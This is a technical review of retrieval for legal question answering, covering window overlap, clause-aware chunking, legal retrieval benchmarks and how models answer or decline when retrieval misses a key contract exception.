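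Across all seven tests, Claude scored at most 0.4 points lower with search and up to 40 points higher. Some of the texts were longer than Claude's 200,000-token limit, which may explain part of the largest gains. GPT 5.6 Sol, with a limit of about a million tokens, still gained between 1 and 31 points, so even a recent model can lose accuracy when it is given the whole text at once. *SagaScale* found the opposite on novels that fit the models' limits, where the whole text beat repeated search by 4.4% on average.

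In the services agreement, a search for "liability" should lead to clause 14.2. If the model then reads 6,000 characters from there, or about 1,500 tokens, it will also see clause 14.5, which comes about 700 tokens later. If it stops before clause 14.5, it can still search for that clause, provided it notices the words "subject to clause 14.5". A model that receives four fixed passages can't run this second search.

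Searching by words becomes harder in a large collection. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on questions about novels. With one book, OpenAI's Codex found the right passages by searching for names, and an index of chapter summaries did not help it. With 20 books, its score on open questions fell to 0.26 without an index and 0.46 with one. A lawyer probably needs an index to search a firm's archive, but may not need one for a single agreement.

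A simpler compromise is to search for small passages but give the model the larger sections they come from. In *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain*, Kulkarni, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary retrieval with a system that does this and also filters the passages and extracts information from the sections. On 546 questions about legal and tax documents, the system gave 182 complete answers, compared with 96 for ordinary retrieval, but the number of incorrect answers hardly changed (24, compared with 23). If clauses 14.2 and 14.5 are in the same section, this approach would give the model both, though it could still misread them.

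Hany and colleagues went further and built the cross-references into the search. Their model first reads an index that describes each clause and flags features such as a limit on liability. The model then chooses up to ten clauses, and the software adds every clause that those refer to. If the model chose clause 14.2, the software would add clause 14.5, even if the model ignored the four words that mention it.

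The judge called every comparison with the whole text a tie on the 18 answerable questions. On the lawyer's 15 questions, it preferred the whole text 12 times and the index 13 times across five versions of the index. Retrieval by embeddings had lost the same comparison 26 to 6 over four runs. The researchers have not tested whether following cross-references caused the improvement. When they made the judge choose a winner on all 15 questions for one version of the index, it chose the whole text 10 times, which could be chance.

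The index would save little on a single contract. For the six transaction documents, it was about 60% as long as the documents. At that ratio, the index to the services agreement would be 36,000 tokens long, and with caching, rereading the whole agreement would cost slightly less than reading the index and fetching the clauses.

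## How splitting the document into overlapping windows affects what can be found

A system that retrieves stored passages may split a clause between two of them, which cannot happen when a model reads or searches the whole agreement. Overlap between passages usually keeps a short clause whole in at least one of them, but it works poorly for long clauses. It also cannot bring together a rule and an exception that are further apart than the length of one passage, as clauses 14.2 and 14.5 usually are.

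### How often a window cuts a clause

Suppose the software splits a document of $D$ tokens into windows of $W$ tokens, each repeating the last $O$ tokens of the one before. Each window then starts $W-O$ tokens after the previous one, a rule that Amiri and Bocklitz (2025), in *Chunk Twice, Embed Once*, also use. The first window covers $W$ tokens and every later one adds $W-O$ new ones, so $n$ windows cover $W+(n-1)(W-O)$ tokens. Setting this equal to $D$ and solving for $n$ gives

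$$n = \frac{D-O}{W-O}$$

rounded up. With windows of 600 tokens and an overlap of 120, the 60,000-token services agreement yields 59,880/480, or 125 windows. Without overlap it yields 100.

A clause of $L$ tokens stays whole if at least one window contains all of it. A given window does so if the clause begins at any of the window's first $W-L+1$ positions. Since a new window starts every $W-O$ tokens, a clause at a random position stays whole with probability

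$$P = \min\left(1,\ \frac{W-L+1}{W-O}\right) \quad \text{for } L \le W$$

The probability reaches 1 when $L$ is at most $O+1$, so an overlap of 120 tokens keeps every clause of up to 121 tokens whole in at least one window. The table covers longer clauses.

| Clause length in tokens | Whole without overlap | Whole with an overlap of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 100% |
| 132 | 78% | 98% |
| 300 | 50% | 63% |
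| 500 | 17% | 21% |
| More than 600 | 0% | 0% |

The 132 tokens in the second row are the average length of the text that annotators marked as the source of an answer in the *Legal-DC* test on Chinese laws and regulations (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026). Overlap seems useful for a clause of that length. But the longest source text in the test had 2,006 tokens, too many to fit in a 600-token window.

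A clause longer than the overlap may not appear whole in any window. Overlap raises the chance that it will by the same factor as it raises the number of windows, here 1.25. Bennani and Moslonka give this factor as $1/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of each window that repeats the one before.

The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because a cut clause may still be usable. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) illustrates this with the German Civil Code's section on leases. The first window ends after "maintain it in this", and the second starts at "in a condition suitable for use". Neither contains the whole sentence, because the overlap is shorter than the sentence. The first window still makes clear that the landlord must maintain the property, but the part of the sentence in the second does not identify who must do so.

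### Why overlap cannot join clauses 14.2 and 14.5

Clause 14.5 starts about 700 tokens after the start of clause 14.2. If clause 14.5 is 100 tokens long, a window needs about 800 tokens to hold both clauses. A 600-token window cannot hold both, however much the windows overlap, because overlap only repeats the text next to a cut.

Longer windows can hold both clauses, but windows of 1,000 tokens with an overlap of 200 would do so only 25% of the time. To guarantee it, the designer would need an overlap of at least 799 tokens, which means repeating much of the text. For example, each 1,600-token window could repeat half of the one before.

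*Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) describes a system with even longer windows, of about 5,000 tokens with an overlap of 2,500. A 50% overlap gave the best precision among overlaps of 10% to 90%, but the comparison did not include windows without overlap. In the services agreement, windows this long would always keep the two clauses together. But four windows could cover a third of the agreement, so the customer might prefer to paste in the whole document.

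Heavy overlap can also leave less room in the prompt for other clauses. Neighbouring windows share much of their text, so their embeddings lie close together, and a retriever that picks one tends to pick the other. With 600-token windows, only about 4% of 100-token clauses appear whole in two windows when the overlap is 120 tokens, but 67% do when it is 300. If two copies of clause 14.2 take up two of the four places in the prompt, only two are left for other text, such as clause 14.5. *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (2026) proposes a change to the search method to address this problem.

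### Conflicting evidence on overlap

Bennani and Moslonka tested overlap on questions about Wikipedia and found no measurable benefit. They tried passages of 50 to 500 tokens, with either no overlap or 20% overlap. Overlap changed the average similarity between the model's answers and the reference answers by at most 0.004, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and changed the share of exact matches by at most 0.001. They recommend leaving overlap out unless there is evidence that it helps a particular retriever.

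Singh (2026), in *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did find a benefit from overlap. (This Singh is not one of the StrucChunk researchers.) The study used 800 questions about three sets of Indian government rules and the Right to Information Act. A language model wrote each question and copied out the words of the document that answer it. With 256-token passages, the top five retrieved passages contained about 90% of this evidence when neighbours shared 32 tokens, and about 87% when they shared none. An overlap of 32 tokens also beat 64 at all four passage lengths tested, from 128 to 512 tokens.

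The two studies used much the same range of passage lengths, so passage length does not explain their disagreement. Their different measures could explain some of it. Bennani and Moslonka scored the final answers, while Singh scored only retrieval, and a small gain in retrieval may not improve the final answer. But Amiri and Bocklitz also scored only retrieval, on 952 questions about chemistry papers, and found that more overlap mostly made no difference or lowered the scores slightly.

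The amount of overlap seems a better explanation. Amiri and Bocklitz saw few gains, mostly at 16 or 32 tokens of overlap, which fits the best setting for the Indian regulations. A 20% overlap on a 300-token passage is 60 tokens, close to the 64 that did worse than 32 in Singh's test.

The type of document may matter too. A five-token answer from Wikipedia would stay whole 99% of the time in 300-token windows with no overlap, so adding overlap could help very little. Legal rules are longer and come with conditions. Bennani and Moslonka recommend checking their findings on legal documents.

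However, the gain on Indian regulations probably did not come from keeping together rules that would otherwise have been split. In the main experiment, Singh found that over 98% of the evidence was still present in some passage after splitting, whether or not the retriever found it. This held for every method, including 256-token windows with no overlap, though the check was lenient and counted evidence as present if one passage held 80% of its tokens. If keeping rules together were the reason, 64 tokens of overlap should also have worked at least as well as 32, but it did not. More likely, the repeated words made some passages easier to rank, or the difference was partly luck. The three-point gain amounts to about 24 of 800 questions, all tested with a single embedding model.

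For the services agreement, repeating a sentence or so between adjacent passages may help slightly. An overlap of 32 tokens on a 256-token passage increases the number of passages by only about 14%.

The best passage length is also unclear. Amiri and Bocklitz got their worst results with 128 tokens and their best with 384 to 512, while 256 was best on the Indian regulations. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rastogi, 2026) compared five lengths from 150 to 1,000 tokens on technical documents. The F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was highest at 500 tokens, but scores ranged only from 0.67 to 0.72, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 40 questions.

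### Splitting where the law does

Software can split a statute or contract at the document's own divisions instead of after a fixed number of tokens. Prior and colleagues compared the two approaches on the German Civil Code, which they divided into 2,455 sections. They tested 525 questions in everyday language, such as when a tenant who has moved to Berlin can demand her deposit back. Whole sections and subsections gave the highest recall, ahead of fixed windows and several more elaborate methods.

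In one of those methods, a language model chooses where each passage should end. When it split the provisions on minors, it put a boundary between the first and second sentences of § 112. Under the first sentence, a minor who has permission to run a business has unlimited capacity to make contracts for it. The second excludes contracts that need a family court's approval. A retriever could therefore return the rule without its exception.

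Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026) seem to contradict this result in *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*. They tested whether a retriever, given the facts of 12,037 cases from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, could find the provisions the court had cited. The table shows recall of the right section per 1,000 words of passage length, with five passages retrieved.

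| Passage | Recall per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Numbered item | 3.25 |
| Sentence | 3.20 |
| Subsection | 1.93 |
| Fixed window of 100 words | 1.10 |
| Whole section | 0.85 |

Whole sections did worst in Siddig and colleagues' study but were among the best in Prior and colleagues' study. Much of the difference comes from how the studies scored retrieval. Prior and colleagues gave full credit for finding the right section, however long the passage was. Siddig and colleagues divided recall by average passage length, reasoning that longer passages cover more citations simply because they contain more text.

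For two of the rows, the scores can be converted back to the share of cited sections found. Subsections averaged about 71 words, so five of them found about 14%, compared with 11% for five 100-word windows. Splitting by subsection found slightly more with less text. Both figures are low, probably because an account of what happened to someone shares few words with an abstract rule.

To answer the question, the customer needs the shortest passage that contains both the rule and anything that limits it. Neither scoring method quite measures this. A method that ignores length would give a perfect score to a passage containing the entire code, while one that penalizes every word would score the first sentence of § 112 higher without its exception.

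Siddig and colleagues also tried adding the provisions that each retrieved passage cites. For sentences, this raised the subsection-level score from 2.28 to 2.40, but the score fell below its starting point once they counted the added words. Adding clause 14.5 to clause 14.2 could therefore lower the score by this measure.

### LegalBench-RAG

Tests on contracts mostly use LegalBench-RAG, which Pipitone and Houir Alami (2024) built to measure retrieval alone. It has nearly 6,900 questions about 714 non-disclosure agreements, commercial contracts, merger agreements and privacy policies. The researchers took four collections already annotated by legal experts and traced each annotated clause to its position in the original document. They estimate that replicating the annotations for the commercial contracts alone would cost about $2 million.

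Each question names a document and asks something about it. One asks whether a promotion agreement between Exact Sciences and Pfizer includes a right of first refusal or a similar right. The marked answer is the text from character 51,520 to 52,804 of that agreement.

Recall is the share of the marked characters that the retrieved passages contain, and precision is the share of the retrieved characters that are marked. In the Pfizer example, the marked text is 1,284 characters long. If eight 500-character passages contain all of it, recall is 100% and precision is 1,284/4,000, or 32%. Precision is usually much lower because most marked texts are short.

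Scoring by character avoids giving a long passage full credit for one relevant line, provided that readers look at both precision and recall. However, it does not distinguish a rule from an exception. Suppose the marked text for the customer's question were 300 characters of the rule in clause 14.2 and 200 characters of the exception in clause 14.5. A retriever that found only the text in clause 14.2 would score 60% for recall, and the model could still tell the customer that the cap applies.

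The benchmark is also harder than the customer's task in one way. The customer has only one agreement, but the benchmark's retriever must find the right document before it can find the right clause.

Most later work uses a smaller version with 776 questions on 72 documents. On this version, Pipitone and Houir Alami compared plain 500-character windows with a recursive splitter, which tries to break at paragraphs first, then at sentences, then at words. They call the recursive splitter the better method, but in their tables its recall with eight passages is 26.3%, against 34.5% for plain windows.

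Some results in the tables may be mixed up. The results for plain windows followed by a reranker (a second model that reorders the retrieved passages) are almost identical to those for recursive splitting without a reranker. These figures are therefore not a safe basis for concluding that either method of splitting is better.

### StrucChunk

StrucChunk, the method of Singh and colleagues, tries to keep both the boundaries of legal provisions and the links between them. It prepares a document as follows:

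1. Parse the document into its chapters and sections, and note which sections refer to which.
2. Put each section's place in the hierarchy in front of its text, for example "CrPC 1973 > Chapter XII > Section 167" for India's Code of Criminal Procedure.
3. Find up to three cross-references in the section and add a 200-character summary of each provision it refers to.
4. Keep the result whole if it has at most 768 tokens.
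5. Split anything longer at paragraph breaks, or at the ends of sentences if necessary, and pack the pieces into windows of 512 tokens with an overlap of 15%.

The system then uses hybrid retrieval, merging the dense and keyword rankings by this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{60+\text{rank by embedding}} + \frac{1}{60+\text{rank by keyword}}$$

A passage that comes third in both rankings scores 0.0317, while one that comes first in one ranking and tenth in the other scores 0.0307.

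The third step could solve the customer's problem. If the parser treats clause 14.2 as its own section, the passage will contain the clause followed by a summary of clause 14.5. The summary has room for the words "the limit in clause 14.2 shall not apply to a Data Breach", which are under 60 characters. The model would then receive the exception even if the retriever never returned clause 14.5.

The result would be worse if the parser treated the whole of clause 14 as one section. That section would be over 768 tokens, so the software would split it. The published algorithm adds the summaries to the end of the section before splitting, so they would go into the last piece, which may be far from clause 14.2.

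The software also finds cross-references by looking for patterns such as "Section 167", which worked for 88% of a sample the researchers checked by hand. It misses references made through a defined term. For example, Clause 14.5 depends on the definition of "Data Breach" on page 3 but does not give its location.

### How much StrucChunk gains

On the smaller version of LegalBench-RAG, StrucChunk with merged rankings reached a recall of 48.18% with eight retrieved passages. The best of the simpler systems, which used recursive splitting and dense retrieval, reached 23.59%. Singh and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 104%.

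Precision, by contrast, fell from 3.85% to 2.07% because StrucChunk's passages are longer. Recall divided by precision equals the amount of retrieved text divided by the amount of marked text. This ratio is about 6 for the simpler system and 23 for StrucChunk, so StrucChunk retrieved nearly four times as much text. The table compares the two systems at roughly equal amounts of text.

| StrucChunk passages | Recall | Simpler system's passages | Recall |
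|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 4 | 16.4% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 8 | 23.6% |
| 4 | 36.6% | 16 | 33.9% |
| 8 | 48.2% | 32 | 43.6% |
| 16 | 57.0% | 64 | 51.3% |

On this comparison, StrucChunk has no advantage with a single passage and gains up to six points with more passages. Most of the doubling seems to come from retrieving more text, though the calculation is rough because it uses averages over many questions. Singh and colleagues argue that a model does better with a complete provision than with a fragment. That is plausible, but their scores do not test it.

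The gains also varied by document type. With eight passages, StrucChunk's recall was 71% on privacy policies, 46% on commercial contracts and 17% on merger agreements. Merger agreements are by far the longest documents in the set, averaging about 350,000 characters, and the closest in length to the services agreement.

Current systems can find more than these figures show. *AI-Voyager* (2026) reports a recall of 99.1% on the same 776 questions with 15 passages per question. It measures recall in passages rather than characters, so this figure is not comparable with StrucChunk's 48%.

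Singh and colleagues also tested statutes. On India's Code of Criminal Procedure, the right section was among the top five passages for 80% of questions, compared with 56% for ordinary splitting with the same merged ranking. Some of the questions name the section they are about, which helps a method that writes the section number into every passage. A customer asking about leaked records would not get that help, because they would not know to mention clause 14.5. On the Code of Civil Procedure, recall rose from 31% to 58% on questions about cross-references, but only from 10% to 11% on plain factual questions.

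The researchers wrote these questions with the help of AI. A law graduate checked a sample of 100, but the paper gives the agreement rate as "X/100", apparently an unfilled placeholder.

One test used 3,730 questions on Thai financial law from other researchers to separate the effects of the method's parts. All three versions tested used the same embedding model.

| Passages | Right section in the top five |
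|---|---|
| Fixed size, up to 553 characters | 59.4% |
| One whole section each | 86.1% |
| StrucChunk | 85.6% |

The entire gain comes from keeping sections whole. Adding the section's place in the hierarchy and the summaries of other provisions raised the score by 1.9 points on questions about sections that refer to another section, but lowered it by 1.6 points on the rest.

Even the large gain from whole sections owes a lot to the scoring. Fixed-size passages were scored as failing on every question where the right section was longer than 553 characters, which was 29.6% of them, and they scored 84.5% on the rest. A model that received both halves of a long section might well have answered correctly, but retrieving both halves still counted as a failure.

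### From better passages to better answers

Singh and colleagues never had a model answer the questions, so their results cannot show whether StrucChunk reduces fabricated or unsupported answers. They do cite results from the creators of the Thai test, where switching from fixed-size passages to whole sections raised the answers' F1 score only from 0.722 to 0.739. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models made up for poor retrieval with what they had learned in training. If so, the benefit could be larger for a private contract, which the model cannot have learned. Alternatively, the fixed-size passages may have been better than their retrieval score implied.

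Li and colleagues measured both retrieval and answers on 2,475 questions about Chinese laws and regulations. The table shows their results for Qwen3-max, the strongest of the three models they tried.

| Passages | Retrieval recall | Answer precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | – | 45.3% |
| Ordinary passages | 78.0% | 59.6% |
| One article of law each | 82.1% | 62.5% |
| Both kinds together | 85.2% | 63.7% |

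Splitting by article improved the answers by about three points, and storing the text both ways added one more. Retrieval of any kind made a much bigger difference than the method of splitting. The researchers also had an AI model grade the answers, but those grades are hard to use because what appears to be the same system scores 62.5 in one table and 81.3 in another.

Better retrieval can even come with worse answers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several passage sizes and numbers of passages. Using five short passages put the right evidence in the prompt most often, but using three passages of the same size produced considerably more accurate answers. The paper suggests that the longer prompt overloaded the model or that the software cut off part of the prompt.

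## What happens when the wrong passage is retrieved

Tests of StrucChunk and most other splitting methods evaluate only how the retriever ranks passages, so they cannot show what a model does with the wrong ones. The argument for retrieval depends on the retriever finding the text that settles the question, and on the model refusing to answer when the retriever fails to find it. Testing that argument requires examining the model's answers as well as the rankings.

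### Legal RAG Bench

Butler and Butler released Legal RAG Bench in March 2026, a test in which each question is meant to need one particular passage, known as the gold passage. They divided a manual of Victorian criminal law into 4,876 passages, picked passages at random and wrote 100 questions by hand. They worded the questions as differently from the passages as they could, so that a retriever could not succeed just by matching words.

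Butler and Butler tested all six combinations of three embedding models and two language models on the same 100 questions, keeping everything else the same. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, including its own, and their internal review found its grades 99% accurate. An answer counted as correct if it contained the content of an expert's reference answer, and as supported if the retrieved passages backed it. For each system, one percentage point equals one question.

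| Language model | Embedding model | Correct | Supported by the retrieved passages | Gold passage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kanon 2 Embedder | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text Embedding 3 Large | 77% | 96% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Embedding 001 | 75% | 92% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | Kanon 2 Embedder | 93% | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | Text Embedding 3 Large | 76% | 87% | 52% |
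| GPT-5.2 | Gemini Embedding 001 | 73% | 82% | 53% |

The embedding model mattered far more than the language model. Replacing Kanon 2 with Text Embedding 3 Large reduced the number of correct answers by 17 or 18, while replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 reduced it by one or two.

Butler and Butler check for hallucination first, then retrieval errors, then reasoning errors. Suppose the retriever misses clause 14.5 of the services agreement. The answer "capped at twelve months' fees" then counts as a retrieval error, but "capped at 5 million" counts as a hallucination because no passage supports it. The model might have avoided both mistakes if it had seen the clause, so checking in this order understates the harm done by bad retrieval.

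The scheme also has no category for refusals. A refusal does not contain the reference answer, so it counts as incorrect even when the gold passage is missing and refusing is the right response. Legal RAG Bench can therefore show how much retrieval matters, but not whether models refuse when they should.

### Whether poor retrieval causes hallucinations

Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval failures trigger many of the errors that people attribute to hallucination. Their results for GPT-5.2 fit this well. It gave 3 unsupported answers with Kanon 2, 13 with Text Embedding 3 Large and 18 with Gemini Embedding 001. The numbers for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 5, 4 and 8, which show no clear trend. The paper also averages the two language models, which gives 4, 8.5 and 13 but hides the difference between them.

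In the paper's statistical tests, GPT-5.2's answers were supported 9 or 10 percentage points less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro's with the two weaker embedding models. Gaps that large would arise by chance only 3% or 4% of the time. With Kanon 2, the tests found no difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Butler and Butler suggest that GPT-5.2 may be much more likely to hallucinate when the passages are irrelevant. That is a reasonable reading, but a finding about one model does not justify their broader statement that retrieval failures cause most hallucinations in legal products already in use, none of which they tested.

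Even for GPT-5.2, how often the retriever finds the gold passage cannot fully explain the number of unsupported answers. Text Embedding 3 Large and Gemini Embedding 001 found it almost equally often, yet GPT-5.2 gave five more unsupported answers with Gemini Embedding 001. This could be chance, or the other passages that Gemini Embedding 001 returned may have been less useful. Comparing the questions for which a single system found the gold passage with those for which it did not would be more informative, but the published tables give only totals.

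Gemini 3.1 Pro's steady rate of supported answers is also less reassuring because the retrieved passages supported at least 19 of its 23 incorrect answers with Text Embedding 3 Large. Some of these may have been refusals, which would be the right response, but others may have been misreadings like "capped at twelve months' fees".

### Correct answers without the gold passage

With Text Embedding 3 Large as the retriever, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 of 100 questions correctly, although the retriever found the gold passage for only 52. Even if the model got all 52 of those right, it must have answered at least 25 of the other 48 correctly.

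Most of these answers probably came from other passages that contained the same information. Only four of this system's 100 answers were unsupported, so at least 21 of the 25 had support in what the retriever returned. Butler and Butler accept that other passages can be relevant, so they do not record a retrieval error when the answer is correct and supported. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes how to turn the same benchmark's questions into unanswerable ones. The method removes both the gold passage and the other passages on its topic, presumably because those other passages would often contain enough to answer the question.

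The model may also have known the answer from training, since Victorian criminal law is public. This seems more likely for GPT-5.2, which answered at least 24 questions correctly without the gold passage and gave 13 unsupported answers in all. Guessing could also have helped, because a model with no relevant passage has an even chance on a yes-or-no question, such as the one on whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused.

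Little of this helps the customer with the services agreement. A manual for judges may explain the same rule under several offences, but a contract usually states an exception once. If the retriever misses clause 14.5, there may be no other passage that states the exception, and the model cannot have learned the clause in training. A retriever that finds the gold passage half the time would probably do more damage on a contract than it did here.

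### The same embedding models on Canadian judgments

Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2 Embedder and that sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this in the paper and have released their questions and code, so anyone can rerun the test. But a company that writes a test may unintentionally choose material that suits its product, so results from other researchers matter.

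Zhao and colleagues tested two embedding models, Kanon 2 and Gemini Embedding 001, on 532 questions about Canadian law, using a collection of 1,117 documents, mostly judgments. The makers of both models gave them free credits. Law students and a paralegal had marked an average of six documents per question as relevant. The table shows the share of these that each model, used on its own, ranked in its top ten.

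| Maximum passage length in characters | Kanon 2 | Gemini Embedding 001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| 4,096 | 33.6% | 37.8% |
| 8,192 | 35.2% | 41.3% |

On Canadian judgments, Gemini Embedding 001 was slightly ahead of Kanon 2 at every passage length, although it was 33 points behind on the Victorian manual. Google's newer Gemini Embedding 2 reached 44.9% with passages of up to 4,096 characters. Kanon 2 improved to as much as 40.6% with a reranker from the same company, only matching Gemini Embedding 001 without a reranker.

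Both results could be right, because finding the one passage in a manual that states a rule is a different task from finding several judgments with similar facts, and Kanon 2 may be better at the first. The 33-point gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that Kanon 2 is the best choice for contracts, which neither test included.

The Canadian percentages are low partly because some relevant documents had not been marked as relevant. Experts found more of them when they read what the four best systems had retrieved for 30 questions. Adding these documents to the list raised the systems' ranking scores substantially, but it lowered recall for most of them because there were now more documents to find. The order of the systems barely changed, so the original scores seem fairly reliable for comparing systems but not for judging how good any one of them is.

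Other results were plainly wrong. One question came from someone whose former partner kept entering their home uninvited, even after the police became involved. Two of the systems returned a judgment about police officers who entered a murder suspect's home without permission. Another returned a passage from a case about violence and threats against a partner, but the passage did not discuss entering a home. Each passage shared a topic with the question but concerned a different legal issue.

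Searching twice can help when the user does not know the legal terms. In Zhao and colleagues' method, a model drafts an answer from the first results, and the system then uses the draft to search again. Embedding models alone ranked results better for questions in a lawyer's style than for those in a lay person's. The second search narrowed that gap, probably because the drafts used legal language, but the overall gain was small. With Gemini Embedding 2, recall rose from 44.9% to 45.6%.

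### Keyword and dense retrieval compared

On the Canadian questions, keyword retrieval had a recall of at most 19% in the top ten, compared with 33% to 45% for dense retrieval without a reranker. With one embedding model and passages of up to 1,024 characters, adding keyword results to the dense results lowered recall from 36% to 30%. Reranking the combined results raised recall back to 36%, the same as reranking the dense results alone.

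Das and colleagues reported the opposite on European law. They measured how many of the claims in each reference answer the retrieved passages supported. They concluded that keyword retrieval was consistently better for both the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code, but their table supports this only for the GDPR.

| Law | Language model that wrote the answers | Keyword retrieval | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
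| GDPR | All four | 82% to 86% | 65% to 67% |
| Civil code | Llama and Mixtral | 65% | 80% to 81% |
| Civil code | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 91% | 79% to 80% |

The civil code results are hard to believe. Retrieval happens before the language model writes anything, so the choice of language model should not affect these scores. The dense scores are stable, but the keyword score rises from 65% to 91%. Something else must have changed between the runs, and until someone explains what, the civil code results are not good evidence for either method.

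The results for the GDPR and Canadian case law still conflict, and the way the questions were written may explain part of this. Das and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from the text of the law, which makes it easy to reuse the law's wording. The SQuAD question writers may have reused wording from their source passages in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also used a model to write questions, each based on a judgment, but had it imitate lay people and lawyers and vary the facts. They also filtered out questions that hinted at the source document.

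The documents also differ. The GDPR repeats defined terms such as "controller", and a question about a controller's duties will almost certainly use the word. In a collection of judgments, many landlord-tenant disputes will share the same vocabulary, and the relevant ones differ from the rest in who did what to whom.

The choice of dense model may matter as much as either of these. Das and colleagues used E5-Mistral, which is older than the embedding models in the Canadian test, and a current model might have closed the gap on the GDPR. Nobody has run the same dense model on both sets of questions, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes.

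The services agreement resembles the GDPR more than a collection of judgments, because it is a single text with defined terms. Keyword retrieval would probably work well for a lawyer who asks whether the cap applies to a "Data Breach". A customer might instead write "they leaked my records", which shares no useful words with clause 14.5 and so needs dense retrieval. A system that serves both should probably combine the two methods, but its builders should test the combination on questions from both kinds of user.

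### Passages from the wrong document

In a large collection, a retriever can find the right kind of clause in the wrong contract. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on LegalBench-RAG, whose questions name the document they are about. For questions about non-disclosure agreements, in a pool of 362 documents, over 95% of the retrieved passages came from a document other than the one named.

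One question is whether a non-disclosure agreement with a company called Evelozcity allows the other party to develop similar information independently. The ordinary system's top result was the title of a different company's agreement. The clause that answers the question refers to "the Recipient" and never mentions Evelozcity. Once the software separates it from the rest of the agreement, nothing in the passage connects it to the company. Non-disclosure agreements are also largely standard text, so hundreds of passages may look almost equally relevant.

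An answer based on the wrong passage could be very convincing. A model that reads a clear clause from the wrong agreement can quote it accurately and give an answer that the clause fully supports. The answer might even be true of the right agreement, if both use the same standard wording, but a lawyer would have no reason to trust it.

Reuter and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a summary of the whole document to every passage:

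1. A language model writes one summary of each document, about 150 characters long.
2. Software splits the document into passages of up to 500 characters, without overlap.
3. It puts the summary in front of each passage.
4. The embedding model converts the summary and passage together into one embedding.

Each passage of the Evelozcity agreement now includes the agreement's summary, which names the company. With the summaries added, the system ranked the right clause first.

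Across the benchmark's four document types, the summaries roughly halved the share of passages retrieved from the wrong document, though 19% still were on average. Non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies remained the most difficult. Precision and recall also improved, and the method needs only one language model call per document.

Longer summaries, generated with a prompt designed by two legal experts, did not help. The prompt asked for whatever distinguishes one agreement from another, such as its duration and governing law. With these summaries, the system found the right agreement for the Evelozcity question but returned its opening paragraph. Reuter and colleagues suspect that a detailed summary can outweigh the passage that follows it, or that a small embedding model cannot fit so much into one list of numbers. When they lengthened the passages to 800 characters and kept the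 short summary, the share of retrieved passages from the wrong document rose to 35%, perhaps because the summary was now a smaller part of the text.

Adding keyword retrieval, which can match a company's name exactly, made little difference to which document the system chose. At its heaviest weighting, it cut the wrong-document share by only about one percentage point and lowered recall from 42% to 37%.

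The customer with one services agreement cannot retrieve a passage from the wrong document, however bad the ranking is. A law firm with a large archive can get the same benefit if its software restricts the search to the named contract before ranking anything. The summaries would then be useless and possibly harmful, because all 120 passages would begin with the same 150 characters, which cannot help to choose between them and would make their embeddings more alike. The problem returns if somebody uploads an earlier draft or an amendment alongside the signed agreement, since the two versions of clause 14 might differ by a few words.

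### Answering from insufficient passages

The retriever can search the right document and still miss clause 14.5. Whether the customer then gets a false answer depends on the model. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates cases where the model had enough information from cases where it did not. Passages are sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definite answer, whether or not that answer is true, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

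By this definition, clause 14.2 alone is insufficient. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label most of their examples, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of a difficult set of 115 examples.

The researchers tested several models from 2024 on general-knowledge questions and found that supplying passages made them refuse less often:

| Model | Refusals without passages | Refusals with passages |
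|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Retrieval is meant to cause some of this drop, since many of the passages did contain the answer. But all the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of passages may make a model more confident.

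The models also answered correctly on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. In many cases they had learned the answer in training or could fill in one missing fact. In others the question had only two possible answers, or the labeller had made a mistake. A system that refused whenever the passages were insufficient would lose all these correct answers. For a private contract it would mostly lose lucky guesses, though these may be common for questions with only two likely answers, such as "Is liability capped?"

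### Why later tests disagree

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) seems to contradict Joren and colleagues. The study tested 27 models on questions about the computer game Minecraft, 300 of which concerned features added after the document collection's cut-off date. On average, the models correctly declined to answer in 17.1% of cases without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages.

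Joren and colleagues measured refusals across all questions, including many that the passages answered, while Thakur and colleagues counted refusals only where neither the documents nor, as far as they could check, the model's training held the answer. A model can therefore refuse less often overall and still refuse more often when it should. Retrieval clearly helps on Thakur and colleagues' measure, though the models still answered over 40% of the questions they should have refused.

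Many of the failures were false denials rather than invented facts. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one model answered that the item does not exist in the game. It had been given only passages that did not mention the item. Similarly, a model that never received clause 14.5 of a contract, which contains an exception for data breaches, might answer that "the agreement has no exception for data breaches". This is worse than answering "I don't know", because the customer would assume that the whole contract had been searched.

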